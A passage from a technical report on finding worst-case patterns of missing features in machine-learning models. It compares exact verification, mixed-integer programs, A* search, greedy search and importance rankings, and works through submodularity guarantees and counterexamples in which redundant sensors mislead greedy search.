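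Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 image classifiers, leaving out images for which they already knew of a successful attack within the budget. They ran it on a server with four high-end graphics processors and limited each image to 30 minutes, or an hour for the largest network.

| Pixels the attacker may change | Cases tested | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 98.8% |
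| 5 | 740 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 57% |

With a budget of five, FocusBranch proved 641 of the 740 cases safe, compared with 100 for CoVerD and 375 for an improved version of CoVerD. The time limit was much shorter than the five hours per image that CoVerD's developers had allowed. Deng and colleagues used only a budget of three for the largest network, which has 34,688 units, and for the colour-photograph network, because their bounds were already loose there.

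The attacker in these tests can set pixels to any permitted value, so the proofs of safety also cover removing pixels by setting them to one of those values. A successful attack does not show that removal would also succeed, because the attack may depend on a value that a missing pixel would never receive.

### Writing the model as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. General-purpose solvers can handle such problems, so the evaluator only has to write the model and the budget in this form. For a fixed input, the budget and the formula for filling in replacement values are already linear in $\alpha$. The ReLU unit is harder to include because its output, $z = \max(0, a)$ for an incoming total $a$, is not linear in $a$.

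If the evaluator knows that $a$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, they can describe the unit exactly with one extra variable $v$ that is either 0 or 1:

$$z \ge a, \qquad z \ge 0, \qquad z \le u\,v, \qquad z \le a - l\,(1-v)$$

These conditions force $z = a$ when $v = 1$ and $z = 0$ when $v = 0$. The solver first allows every $v$ and $\alpha_j$ to be a fraction, which makes the problem easy and gives an upper bound on the true maximum. It then fixes variables to 0 or 1 one at a time, so it does branch-and-bound on the network's units as well as on the features.

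*Availability Adversarial Attack and Countermeasures for Deep Learning-based Load Forecasting* (Xu and Teng, 2023) uses this method on a network that forecasts electricity demand. The attacker can block up to six weather features but not the date and time, which the operator can check independently. As with sorting for a squared error, the solver searches for the largest upward shift in each forecast and then the largest downward shift.

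If the limits $l$ and $u$ are too narrow, the program may exclude the worst pattern, and if they are too wide, the fractional problem becomes uninformative. For example, when the incoming total is 0, the true output is also 0, but a fractional $v$ allows an output of up to 0.5 with limits of −1 and 1, and up to 5 with limits of −10 and 10. Xu and Teng calculate the limits layer by layer, starting from the fact that each blockable feature must lie between its true value and its replacement value. The ranges tend to widen at every layer, so deep networks are harder for the solver.

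Their network has three hidden layers with 40, 20 and 10 units. The solver took 49.73 milliseconds per input on average, or 3.16 milliseconds when they ran many inputs in parallel. At these rates, their 32,000 inputs take about half an hour one at a time, or 1.7 minutes in parallel.

Exhaustive search would probably have been faster than the mixed-integer program. Six blockable features allow only 64 patterns, and the network has about 1,500 weights, so trying every pattern takes fewer than 100,000 multiplications. An ordinary processor can do that in well under a millisecond. A mixed-integer program is worth using when there are far more patterns, but this experiment does not show how well the solver would perform then.

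In one set of tests, where the mean replaced each blocked feature and the attack lowered the forecast, the worst pattern usually blocked three features even when the attacker could block all six. An evaluator can't assume this in advance and search only small sets, because the solver had to consider the larger sets to establish that they were no worse.

A shared pattern is much harder for a mixed-integer solver to find. Each input needs its own copy of the 70 hidden units, so a data set of 10,000 inputs needs 700,000 zero-or-one variables, all connected through the same $\alpha$. For per-example patterns, the solver can solve 10,000 small problems separately.

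In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015), Kantchelian and colleagues wrote a mixed-integer program for tree ensembles. One group of variables records the yes-or-no answer to each question in the trees, and another records which leaf is active in each tree. Constraints ensure that exactly one leaf per tree is active and that it agrees with the answers.

The program is simpler for missing features, because each feature has only two possible values. If plant A reports 60 megawatts and its replacement value is 0, the answer to "is A below 20?" is yes only if A is missing. The answer to "is A below 70?" is yes either way. A single variable $\alpha_A$ therefore determines the answer to every question about A, however many thresholds the trees use. The problem can still be slow to solve if there are many trees and leaves.

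If the solver reports that no solution exists, no attack exists within the stated limits. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that the program can also minimise any other linear objective, so an evaluator can give each feature its own removal cost.

An evaluator testing thousands of inputs can save time by using what earlier searches found. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 attacks on each of two data sets and found that fewer than a tenth of the features appeared in more than 5 per cent of the attacks. Their method first allows changes only to the frequently used features and cuts away the unreachable branches. If this fails, it can return to the full ensemble, so it still finds an attack whenever the original method would. Their methods were 7.7 times faster on average.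 Their attacker could change every feature slightly instead of removing a few completely, so the saving for missing features might differ.

### Searching for the cheapest attack first

When some features are harder to remove than others, the evaluator may want the set with the lowest total difficulty that changes the prediction. Uniform-cost search keeps a list of partial patterns and always extends the one with the lowest total. The first pattern it selects that changes the prediction is the one the evaluator wants, because every pattern left on the list has at least as high a total, and removing more features never lowers it.

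*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) uses a more selective method called A*. For each partial pattern, A* adds the number of removals so far to an estimate of how many more are needed, and extends the pattern with the lowest sum. Suppose a pattern with two removals leaves a margin of 7, and no further removal can lower the margin by more than 3, whatever else is removed. At least three more removals are needed, so the pattern's score is 5. If the search finds a successful pattern with four removals, it need not extend this one.

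A* is guaranteed to find a pattern with the fewest removals if its estimate never exceeds the number of removals still needed. Suppose a pattern has one removal and needs one more, but the estimate is three. Its score is then four, so the search might stop at a different pattern with three removals, although two would have been enough. An estimate of zero always preserves the guarantee but turns A* back into uniform-cost search.

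Kulynych and colleagues base their estimate on how far the input would have to move to change the prediction if features could vary continuously. Allowing continuous changes cannot increase this distance, so the estimate never exceeds the distance actually required. It is easy to compute for a linear model but can take a lot of computation for other models. Uniform-cost search needs only the model's predictions, while A* needs enough information about the model to ensure that its estimate is never too high. Both can run out of memory when the list of partial patterns grows too long.

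Kulynych and colleagues illustrate how slow uniform-cost search can be with a detector of automated Twitter accounts that has two features, each of which can change by up to 30 steps. They put the worst case at 4³⁰ states, which would take 36 years at one nanosecond each. This figure seems to count every sequence of changes separately. Two features with 61 possible values each give only 3,721 different accounts, so a search that records the states it has visited would finish almost immediately. Recording visited states also matters when searching over missing features, because the same five features can be removed in 120 different orders.

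*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) uses uniform-cost search to compute the minimal cost of evading a phishing detector. Each website in the data has 30 features, each of which looks suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The attacker edits features to make them look more legitimate, and changes such as building up web traffic have a higher cost than changes to the page itself. The search finds the exact minimum up to a total cost of 18, in a median time of 0.3 seconds per website with all 30 features.

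The search was that fast largely because the detectors were easy to fool. For all four types of model, the median cost of evasion was 2, so the search usually stopped long before it approached the limit of 18. In one test with stricter costs, between 17 and 19 per cent of the websites could not evade three of the models. For those websites, the search had to try every combination within the cost limit, but that test used only eight features, which allow at most 6,561 combinations. Thirty features allow about 200 trillion, so the median time is a poor guide to how long the search would take on a detector that was hard to evade.

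## How greedy search and importance ranking work

The greedy search that Stratigakos and Andrianesis apply to their wind forecasts needs a trained model, a data set, a list of removable features and a removal budget $\gamma$. It works as follows:

1. Start with every feature present and record the model's average loss over the data set.
2. Take each remaining feature in turn, remove it temporarily on top of the features already removed, and measure the loss.
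3. Find the feature whose removal gives the highest loss.
4. If that loss is at least as high as the current loss, remove the feature permanently. Otherwise stop.
5. Return to step 2 unless $\gamma$ features are now missing.

These steps follow Stratigakos and Andrianesis's prose description, in which a removed feature stays missing for the rest of the search. Their pseudo-code is less clear and, read literally, can restore the first removed feature before testing the next one. The search would then compare the removal of each other feature alone with the first removal, which was chosen because it did the most damage, so it would stop after one feature unless there was a tie.

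Which reading is most damaging to lose depends on the model. When Stratigakos and Andrianesis ran the first round of the search on their linear model for forecasts 15 minutes ahead, the most damaging loss was the target plant's own latest measurement. For one and two hours ahead it was the latest measurement from a neighbouring plant, and for four hours ahead it was one from a different neighbour.

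A run with a budget of five also gives the greedy patterns for budgets of one to four, because each pattern contains the one before it. The true worst patterns may not be nested. In the earlier data set of two examples, where the features contribute (3, 3, −2) and (0, 0, 8) to the margin, feature 3 is the worst single feature to lose, but the worst pair is features 1 and 2.

### Ties and the stopping rule

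Stratigakos and Andrianesis write that the search ends when the loss "stops increasing", which suggests that it ends on a tie. In their pseudo-code, however, it continues on a tie and ends only when the loss falls. The difference matters when removing a feature doesn't change the loss until another feature is missing too.

The same two examples show this with a budget of three. Greedy search removes feature 3 first, which gives an average hinge loss of 0.5. Also removing either feature 1 or feature 2 leaves the loss at 0.5, so a search that stopped when no removal increased the loss would stop there. A search that continues removes both and reaches a loss of 1.0, still below the worst case of 1.5, which comes from removing features 1 and 2 but keeping feature 3.

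If the search keeps removing features when the loss stays the same, the pattern can fill with features that the model ignores. After the search, the evaluator can try restoring each removed feature in turn, and keep it restored if the loss does not fall. The evaluator also needs a fixed rule for choosing between equally damaging features, such as taking the first in the list, or two runs of the same search may give different patterns.

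Stopping when the loss falls can miss a more damaging pattern, because two removals that each lower the loss may raise it together. An evaluator can instead continue until the budget runs out and report the most damaging pattern found. This pattern is at least as damaging as the one found by stopping early, because the longer search also includes that one.

### What a run costs

The first round tests $p$ features, the next tests $p-1$, and so on for $\gamma$ rounds. After the initial measurement with every feature present, the number of evaluations is at most

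$$p + (p-1) + \dots + (p-\gamma+1) = \gamma p - \frac{\gamma(\gamma-1)}{2}$$

Greedy search needs 110 evaluations for 24 features and a budget of five, and 300 if all 24 features may go missing. At the earlier rate of 10 milliseconds per pattern, these searches take 1.1 and 3 seconds, compared with 9 minutes and 47 hours for exhaustive search. With 100 features and a budget of five, greedy search needs 490 evaluations and takes about five seconds instead of nine days.

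The evaluations within a round are independent, so the evaluator can run them in parallel. The rounds themselves must run in order because each starts from the previous round's choice.

Greedy search, unlike exhaustive search, needs separate runs to find the worst shared pattern and the worst pattern for each example. These runs can share the first round of measurements, but after that the search for one patient may continue from a missing blood test and the search for another from a missing scan.

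### Ranking the features once

A one-shot importance ranking scores every feature once and removes the top $\gamma$ features together. If a feature's score is the loss after removing only that feature, the ranking uses the scores from the first round of greedy search and skips the later rounds.

The invented example below has four features and a budget of two missing features. The loss is 1.0 when all four are present. Each row gives the loss when its feature is missing, either alone or with one other feature.

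| Missing feature | Alone | With B | With C | With D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| B | 2.5 | | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| C | 1.5 | | | 1.6 |
| D | 1.0 | | | |

One-shot ranking removes A and B, because removing each of them alone does the most damage, and the loss is 3.2. Greedy search also removes A first. It then tests the other three features with A missing and chooses C, for a loss of 4.0, the highest of any pair in the table. Ranking takes four evaluations after the initial one, greedy search takes seven, and testing every pattern would take ten.

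These numbers could arise if the model relied on the difference between A and B. Removing either would make the difference unusable, so removing the other as well would add little to the loss. C could be a partial backup for A, and so matter more once A was missing. Greedy search can detect such a backup after removing A, but it never reconsiders A. If removing B and C together gave a loss of 4.5, the search would still finish with A and C.

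D does no damage alone, but leaving such features out of the search to save time is unsafe in general. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME* that two features can each be irrelevant alone and still be critical together.

Cenacchi and colleagues call their path of removals "greedy", but their algorithm scores each group of features only once, sorts the groups and removes them in that order. This report calls that a one-shot ranking. With 24 groups and their usual depth of ten removals, it takes 35 model evaluations per input, including the initial one. A search that re-scored the remaining groups after each removal would take 196. Their results on how often their path finds the smallest set that changes a prediction therefore apply to one-shot ranking.

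### What the importance scores leave out

A linear forecast shows how several common scores can all choose the same wrong pair. Suppose it uses readings from two plants in a northern valley and two in a southern one. Every reading is scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, and the mean replaces missing readings. Winds within each valley have a correlation of 0.9, and winds in different valleys are uncorrelated. If the model's errors on complete data are uncorrelated with the readings, removing a set $S$ raises the mean squared error by

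$$\sum_{j \in S} w_j^2 \;+\; 2\sum_{j<k,\ j,k \in S} w_j w_k \rho_{jk}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight on reading $j$ and $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between readings $j$ and $k$.

| Plant | Weight | Damage alone | Permutation importance | Shapley value | Gradient times input (relative size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.576 | 0.6 |
| South 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.430 | 0.5 |
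| North 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.376 | 0.4 |
| South 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.340 | 0.4 |

With a budget of two, ranking by any of the scores selects North 1 and South 1, which raises the error by 0.61. Greedy search selects North 1 and then North 2, which raises it by 0.952, the largest rise any pair can cause. When the wind is strong at one northern plant, it is usually strong at the other, so replacing each reading with its mean tends to shift the forecast in the same direction.

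Measuring the damage from removing each feature alone takes one evaluation per feature and uses the replacement value that the deployed system will insert. This measure ignores interactions between features, which are the second sum in the formula. When the damages are additive, as they are for the margin of a linear classifier on a single input, there are no interactions to ignore, so ranking gives the same answer as greedy search.

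Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the records and measures the rise in loss. It also takes one evaluation per feature, or several if the evaluator averages over repeated shuffles. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that, for a linear model with standardised features, a feature's permutation importance depends only on the square of its weight. It therefore ranks the four plants in the same order as single removals do.

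The two rankings can differ for other models. Shuffling one of two closely correlated readings creates records in which one plant is at full power while its neighbour stands still. A random forest or neural network was not trained on records like these and has to extrapolate, so a correlated feature can look important even when it is irrelevant. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes restricted shuffles that keep the new records closer to real ones. It also reports the same problem in other measures, including SHAP, a widely used method for estimating Shapley values. Replacement values can create unrealistic records too, but the deployed model will receive those, so an evaluator testing for missing features has little reason to shuffle.

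A Shapley value takes interactions into account. It is the average damage that removing a feature adds when all the features are removed one by one, taken over all possible orders. In the wind example, each plant gets credit for half of the extra damage it shares with its neighbour, which raises North 2 from 0.16 to 0.376. But the average includes patterns that the adversary won't use, so South 1 gets a similar credit for its link with South 2, even though a pattern that removes South 1 and North 1 leaves South 2 in place.

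Exact Shapley values for 24 features require the loss under all 16.8 million patterns, and anyone who had those losses could pick the pattern with the highest. In practice, analysts sample some of the orders in which features can be removed. A hundred random orders take about 2,400 evaluations, more than 20 times as many as greedy search with a budget of five.

Gradient times input is the score that requires the least computation for a neural network. It multiplies the slope of the output with respect to a feature by the difference between the feature's value and its replacement value. One forward and one backward pass give the score for every feature of an input. But the slope describes only the effect of small changes. If a plant's reading is 60 megawatts and the output levels off above 10, the slope is zero, although replacing the reading with zero might change the forecast greatly.

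Integrated gradients addresses this problem by averaging the slope along a straight line from the replacement values to the real input. In *Greedy PIG*, Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) prove that a feature's score can differ from the effect of restoring that feature while all others are missing only to the extent that features interact. They also show that exact copies of a feature receive equal scores, so an analyst who wants a few informative features may get several copies of the same one. They therefore select the best features, fix them in place, and recompute the scores for the rest.

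### How much re-scoring helps

The most direct comparison comes from attacks on text classifiers. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) replaced words with near-synonyms until the predicted class changed. Greedy search tried every remaining word at each step. The ranking methods fixed an order at the start, for example by deleting each word once and measuring the effect. The table gives results for the language model BERT on Yelp reviews, using one of their three ways of choosing synonyms.

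| Method | Successful attacks | Model queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 39.5% | 810 |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% | 189 |
| Ranking by gradient | 33.2% | 55 |
| Random order | 29.9% | 61 |

On reviews that every method could attack, greedy search changed an average of 3.4 per cent of the words, while ranking by deletion changed 6.9 per cent. For an evaluator estimating a flip budget, this difference matters more than the gap in success rates, because it suggests that ranking could overstate the number of changes needed by a factor of about two. The comparison with missing features is imperfect because every method also searched for the most damaging synonym for each word, which probably explains why even a random order did fairly well.

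Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts when time is short, because its computation time grows in proportion to the number of words, while that of greedy search grows with the square. For missing features, greedy search with a fixed budget $\gamma$ needs at most $\gamma$ times as many evaluations as scoring each feature once, which is manageable when the budget is three or five.

Removing several features per round reduces the number of evaluations but can make the search less accurate. With 24 features and a budget of six, removing two at a time takes 66 evaluations instead of 129. *Sequential Attention for Feature Selection* (2022) tests the same tradeoff when choosing 64 features to keep, in batches of one to 64. On most of the six data sets, larger batches gave worse selections, and in images the chosen pixels clumped together. The mouse protein data set showed the opposite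 trend, perhaps because its features were less redundant.

Searching directly can be faster than computing a score. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022), a search that kept only one partial solution at a time was better than LIME at finding the features a prediction depended on, and more than ten times faster.

### Choosing what to maximise

Greedy search needs a measure that changes after the first removal, but the predicted class often stays the same until enough features are missing. In the program-synthesis experiment, greedy search missed every attack that required two alterations. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* attributes this failure to a similar plateau, where the first alteration could look harmless until a second one took effect.

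A loss with a floor can cause the same problem. Suppose three features contribute 0.5, 2.5 and 3 to a linear classifier's margin, for a total of 6, and the search removes two of them. The hinge loss stays at zero whichever feature is removed first. A greedy search that breaks ties by taking the first feature in the list removes the contribution of 0.5, then reaches another tie, and ends with a loss of zero. A search that minimises the margin instead removes the contributions of 3 and 2.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5 and a hinge loss of 0.5.

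For this reason, Yoo and colleagues guide their searches by the probability of the correct class rather than the predicted label. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) uses a similar measure: how much the model's confidence falls when a set of features is missing.

Probabilities can also stay the same when the margin changes. If the margin is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the predicted class, margins of 18 and 20 both give probabilities so close to 1 that single-precision software rounds them to exactly 1. A search should therefore use the margin where the model provides one. Some tree ensembles output only probabilities, and for these Cenacchi and colleagues compute a margin from the logarithms of those probabilities. A fall in probability from 99.99 to 99.9 per cent barely changes the loss, but it lowers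 the margin from 9.2 to 6.9.

For a shared pattern, the average margin can be misleading because a large fall on one example can outweigh harmful changes on others. But with contributions of (3, 3, −2) and (0, 0, 8), a search guided by the average margin and one guided by the hinge loss both remove feature 3 first and finish with a hinge loss of 0.5. The evaluator can run the search with several measures and compare the resulting patterns by the loss they care about.

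Squared error causes a different problem for individual forecasts. Suppose a forecast is exactly right, and that removing each of four features would shift it by −4, −0.5, +3 and +3 megawatts, and that these shifts add up. Greedy search on the squared error removes the −4 feature first and then the −0.5 feature, for an error of 4.5 megawatts. Removing the other two features instead would produce an error of 6 megawatts. The evaluator can find this larger error by searching once for the largest increase in the forecast and once for the largest decrease, as with sorting.

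### Starting with everything missing

Greedy search can also run in reverse. The evaluator starts with all $p$ features missing and restores them one at a time, always choosing the feature whose return leaves the loss highest, until only $\gamma$ are missing. If $\gamma$ is a maximum, the evaluator can continue restoring features and keep the pattern with the highest loss among those found with at most $\gamma$ missing.

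In the data set with contributions of (3, 3, −2) and (0, 0, 8), the reverse search finds the worst pair of missing features, which the forward search failed to find. With all three features missing, the average hinge loss is 1.0. Restoring feature 1 or feature 2 lowers it to 0.5, but restoring feature 3 raises it to 1.5. The reverse search therefore restores feature 3 in its first round, leaving features 1 and 2 missing. It can find features that back each other up because it starts with all of them missing.

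The reverse search takes $\big(p(p+1) - \gamma(\gamma+1)\big)/2$ evaluations after the initial one to reach a budget of $\gamma$. For 24 features and a budget of five, this is 285 evaluations, compared with 110 for the forward search. Both searches take the same number when the budget is half the number of features, and the reverse search takes fewer when the budget is larger.

The reverse search starts with every feature missing, so the model first receives the same replacement values for every input and gives the same output each time. If the model needs several features together to improve on that output, restoring any one of them makes no difference, and the search has nothing to guide its first choices. Missingness bias can also distort those choices, because inputs with so many missing features are very unlike the training data.

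Axiotis and colleagues also start with replacement values and restore features, but they restore the most useful ones first because they want a small set that reproduces the original prediction. The search in *Less is More* (2025) orders image regions from both ends. While choosing the most important regions, it also places candidates that contribute little at the other end, which leaves fewer candidates to evaluate.

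## When greedy search is guaranteed to come close, and when redundancy defeats it

Greedy search found the worst pair of readings in the two-valley example but missed it in the two-example data set. A 1978 theorem guarantees that the search comes close to the worst pattern under certain conditions. Those conditions often fail when features are missing, usually because some features can stand in for others.

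### The 63 per cent guarantee

Write $D(A)$ for the damage from removing a set of features $A$. Damage is monotone if removing one more feature never lowers it. It is submodular if a feature adds less damage when more features are already missing. In symbols, for any set $A$ contained in a set $B$, and any feature $j$ outside $B$,

$$D(A\cup\{j\}) - D(A)\ \ge\ D(B\cup\{j\}) - D(B)$$

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved that if damage is monotone and submodular, greedy search with a budget of $\gamma$ finds a pattern that does at least $1-(1-1/\gamma)^\gamma$ of the worst damage the budget allows. As the budget grows, this fraction falls towards $1 - 1/e$, about 63 per cent.

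| Budget | Guaranteed share of the worst damage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 3 | 70.4% |
| 5 | 67.2% |
| 10 | 65.1% |
| any size | 63.2% |

The proof is short. Let $A^*$ be the worst set within the budget and $A_t$ the set that greedy search has removed after $t$ rounds. Then

$$\begin{aligned} D(A^*) &\le D(A^*\cup A_t)\\ &\le D(A_t) + \sum_{j\in A^*\setminus A_t}\big[D(A_t\cup\{j\}) - D(A_t)\big]\\ &\le D(A_t) + \gamma\,\big[D(A_{t+1}) - D(A_t)\big] \end{aligned}$$

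The first line holds because damage is monotone, so removing the greedy features in addition to the worst set cannot reduce it. The second line uses submodularity. If we remove the features of $A^*$ one by one after removing $A_t$, each adds no more damage than it would if it were the only feature removed after $A_t$. The third line holds because $A^*$ has at most $\gamma$ features, and none adds more damage than the feature that greedy search removes next.

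Rearranging the result gives

$$D(A^*) - D(A_{t+1})\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)\big[D(A^*) - D(A_t)\big]$$

so every round closes at least a fraction $1/\gamma$ of the remaining gap. At the start the gap is the whole of $D(A^*)$, because removing nothing does no damage. After $\gamma$ rounds, at most $(1-1/\gamma)^\gamma$ of it is left.

Where the theorem applies, the worst damage possible with a budget of five removals is at most 1.5 times the damage that greedy search found. Letting greedy search remove more features strengthens the guarantee. A formula in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (Bian, Buhmann and colleagues, 2017) implies that ten greedy removals do at least 86 per cent of the worst damage possible with five.

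The guarantee applies to the rise in loss, not the loss itself. If a model's loss is 3 with every feature present and 13 under the worst pattern, greedy search will find a pattern with a loss of at least 9.3. The guarantee also requires the budget to be a simple count of features. Under the weighted budget of Dekel and colleagues, choosing the largest single gain can use up the budget too fast, as in the knapsack example.

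Requiring monotone damage excludes some models, including the four-feature linear example, where removing feature 2 after feature 3 corrected the prediction. But submodularity is usually the harder condition to meet. For example, it rules out plateaus, where no single removal adds damage but removing several features together does. Under submodularity, if no single removal adds damage, the second line of the proof shows that $A_t$ is already as bad as the worst set, so the search can safely stop. On a model with a plateau, stopping there could miss almost all of the possible damage.

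### Why redundancy reverses the condition

Let $V$ be the set of all removable features and $F(S)$ the model's performance when only the features in $S$ are available. Damage is the performance lost, $D(A) = F(V) - F(V\setminus A)$, so removing one more feature $j$ adds

$$D(A\cup\{j\}) - D(A) = F(V\setminus A) - F\big(V\setminus(A\cup\{j\})\big)$$

The right-hand side is what feature $j$ contributes to the features that remain, and fewer remain as $A$ grows. If features are redundant, $j$ contributes more when fewer others are present, which means that $F$ is submodular. The damage from removing $j$ therefore increases as $A$ grows, so $D$ is supermodular and the theorem does not apply. If $F$ is supermodular, $D$ is submodular by the same argument.

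Suppose a model works perfectly with either of two thermometers and fails only when both are missing. Adding either one raises performance from 0 to 1, and then adding the other changes nothing, so $F$ is submodular. Removing one thermometer does no damage, but removing both does damage of 1.

For the same reason, greedy search can be good at choosing which features to keep but poor at choosing which to remove. When sensors duplicate each other, someone installing them gains most from the first and less from each duplicate, so the theorem covers the choice of which to install. But an adversary removing them gains nothing until the last one is gone.

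Supermodular damage removes the guarantee, but greedy search may still succeed. In the example of the two valleys, losing the readings from two plants in the same valley does more damage than the sum of losing each alone, while for plants in different valleys the damage is exactly the sum. The damage is therefore supermodular, but greedy search still found the worst pair because the most damaging single reading happened to belong to it.

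### Features that only work together

Greedy search is more reliable when features are useful only in combination. Suppose a fraud detector adds up points from four rules, and each rule works only if all its features are present.

| Rule | Points | Features needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | X and Z |
| 2 | 10 | X |
| 3 | 11 | Y and Z |
| 4 | 10 | Y |

Removing Z disables rules 1 and 3 and loses 22 points, while removing X or Y loses 21. Greedy search with a budget of two therefore removes Z first. Removing X or Y next adds only 10 points, because one of its rules is already disabled, which brings the total to 32. Removing X and Y instead would lose all 42 points. Damage here is monotone and submodular, so the theorem guarantees at least 75 per cent of the worst damage, and the search achieves 76 per cent.

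Real models mix the two kinds of interaction. In the earlier table of four features, removing A and B together does less damage than the sum of their separate damages (2.2 against 3.5), while removing A and C together does more (3.0 against 2.5). The damage is neither submodular nor supermodular, and an evaluator who checked only A and B would wrongly take it to be submodular.

### A counterexample with two inputs

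Greedy search can fail even when damage is monotone, as the next example shows. It also failed on the earlier data set with contributions of (3, 3, −2) and (0, 0, 8), but damage was not monotone there, which could explain the failure.

A linear classifier uses three removable features, a, b and c, and a protected feature that the adversary cannot remove. The same pattern of missing features applies to two inputs, P and Q. On input P, a and b each contribute 2 to the margin, c contributes 0 and the protected feature contributes −1. On input Q, c contributes 1 and the other features contribute 0. The loss is again the hinge loss.

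| Features removed | Margin of P | Margin of Q | Total hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| c and a | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c and b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a and b | −1 | 1 | 2 |

With a budget of two, greedy search first removes c, because no other single removal causes any loss. It then removes a or b, which adds no further loss, so the total is 1. Removing a and b instead gives a loss of 2. Greedy search therefore finds half the worst-case loss, less than the 75 per cent that submodularity would guarantee.

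The shortfall can be arbitrarily large. Let a and b each contribute $M$ to the margin of P, and the protected feature contribute $1-M$. Removing a or b alone leaves a margin of exactly 1, so greedy search behaves as before and ends with a loss of 1. Removing both gives a loss of $M$. With $M = 100$, greedy search reaches only 1 per cent of the worst-case loss.

The hinge loss causes the trouble. When no removable feature contributes negatively, each input's loss is a convex function of the total contribution removed from it. The first removals use up spare margin without raising the loss, and later ones raise it by their full contribution. *Greed is Still Good* (Bai and Bilmes, 2018) lists sums of this form among the standard examples of supermodular functions.

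Other convex losses behave the same way. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) gives an example using a two-feature linear model with the logistic loss, a smooth relative of the hinge. The attacker switches the sign of a disturbance on each feature instead of removing features. The first switch raises the loss by 0.57 and the second by 1.43. Removing two features that each contribute 2 to a margin of 2 would raise the loss by the same amounts.

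If all the removable features of a linear classifier help, damage measured by a convex loss is submodular only if the damages from removing each feature add up. They do add up, for example, when damage is measured as the drop in a single input's margin. Greedy search then finds the exact worst case, as does sorting the features by the damage each causes alone.

### Duplicate sensors

Features a and b in the example could be two copies of one reading. Training often penalises the squares of the weights, which makes a linear model divide the weight equally between identical features. Either copy alone may then be enough to keep the margin above 1.

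A model that switches to a spare sensor when the main one fails has the same weakness, as does a model that the evaluator retrains without the missing feature. Engineers install a second sensor so that losing one does no harm. The first round of greedy search measures only the harm from losing one feature, so a well-designed backup looks irrelevant. The search then uses up its allowed removals on features whose loss does a little harm on its own.

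Each extra copy of a feature adds another removal that has no visible effect. With three copies, the adversary does no damage until it removes the third. A budget of three is enough to remove all the copies, but greedy search will do so only if removing any other feature also does no damage and the ties happen to be broken in favor of the copies.

Treating the redundant copies as one feature removes the problem, but the evaluator can do that only if the copies share a cause of failure, such as a communication link.

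### Ranking by summed margin

A simple method does find the worst pair for inputs P and Q. It adds up each feature's contributions over the inputs and removes the features with the largest totals. Features a and b total 2 each and c totals 1, so it removes a and b. It succeeds because it counts the first two units of margin that P loses, even though losing them does not yet raise the loss.

But the ranking also counts margin that has no effect on the loss. For example, if we add a third input, R, to which c contributes 4 and the protected feature contributes 5, R's margin is 9 with c and 5 without. Its loss is therefore always zero, and the worst pair is still a and b. But the total for c is now 5, so the ranking removes c together with a or b, for a loss of 1, and misses the worst pair.

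No other fast ranking can fix this for every data set unless P = NP, because finding the worst shared pattern is as hard as the clique problem. In the earlier drawing of dots and lines, a feature's summed margin is the number of lines that meet at its dot, so the ranking picks the dots with the most lines, even if no line joins those dots to each other. Ranking by summed margin is still worth running alongside greedy search, because it takes little extra computation and the evaluator can keep whichever pattern does more damage.

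### Backups that do not look like copies

Features can make up for each other's loss without resembling each other. *On the Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Sensor Selection and Attack* (Ye, Woodford and colleagues, 2020) studies a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking changing quantities from a series of sensor readings. An attacker removes sensors to maximize the filter's total squared error. The filter then makes the best use of the remaining sensors, so no replacement value distorts the result.

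One of their examples has three hidden quantities and four sensors that measure without noise. At each moment, the quantity $s_1$ equals its previous value multiplied by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, plus a fresh random disturbance. The quantities $s_2$ and $s_3$ take entirely new random values at every moment. The number $h$ is close to zero.

| Sensor | Reading |
|---|---|
| 1 | $s_1 + h s_2 + h s_3$ |
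| 2 | $s_1 + h s_3$ |
| 3 | $s_2$ |
| 4 | $s_3$ |

If any one of sensors 1, 2 and 3 is missing, the filter can still recover all three quantities exactly from the rest. Without sensor 4, it cannot determine $s_3$, and the squared error rises to about 1. Greedy search therefore removes sensor 4 first. Removing a second sensor then does not increase the error, because any two of the remaining sensors carry the same information as all three.

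The worst pair is sensors 1 and 2. Without them, the filter has no information about $s_1$, and the squared error is $1/(1-\lambda^2)$. This is about 5 when $\lambda = 0.9$ and about 50 when $\lambda = 0.99$, compared with about 1 for the greedy pair. Someone checking for duplicates might well merge sensors 1 and 2, because their readings are nearly equal when $h$ is small. But recovering $s_1$ exactly from sensor 1 requires sensors 3 and 4, while recovering it from sensor 2 requires only sensor 4.

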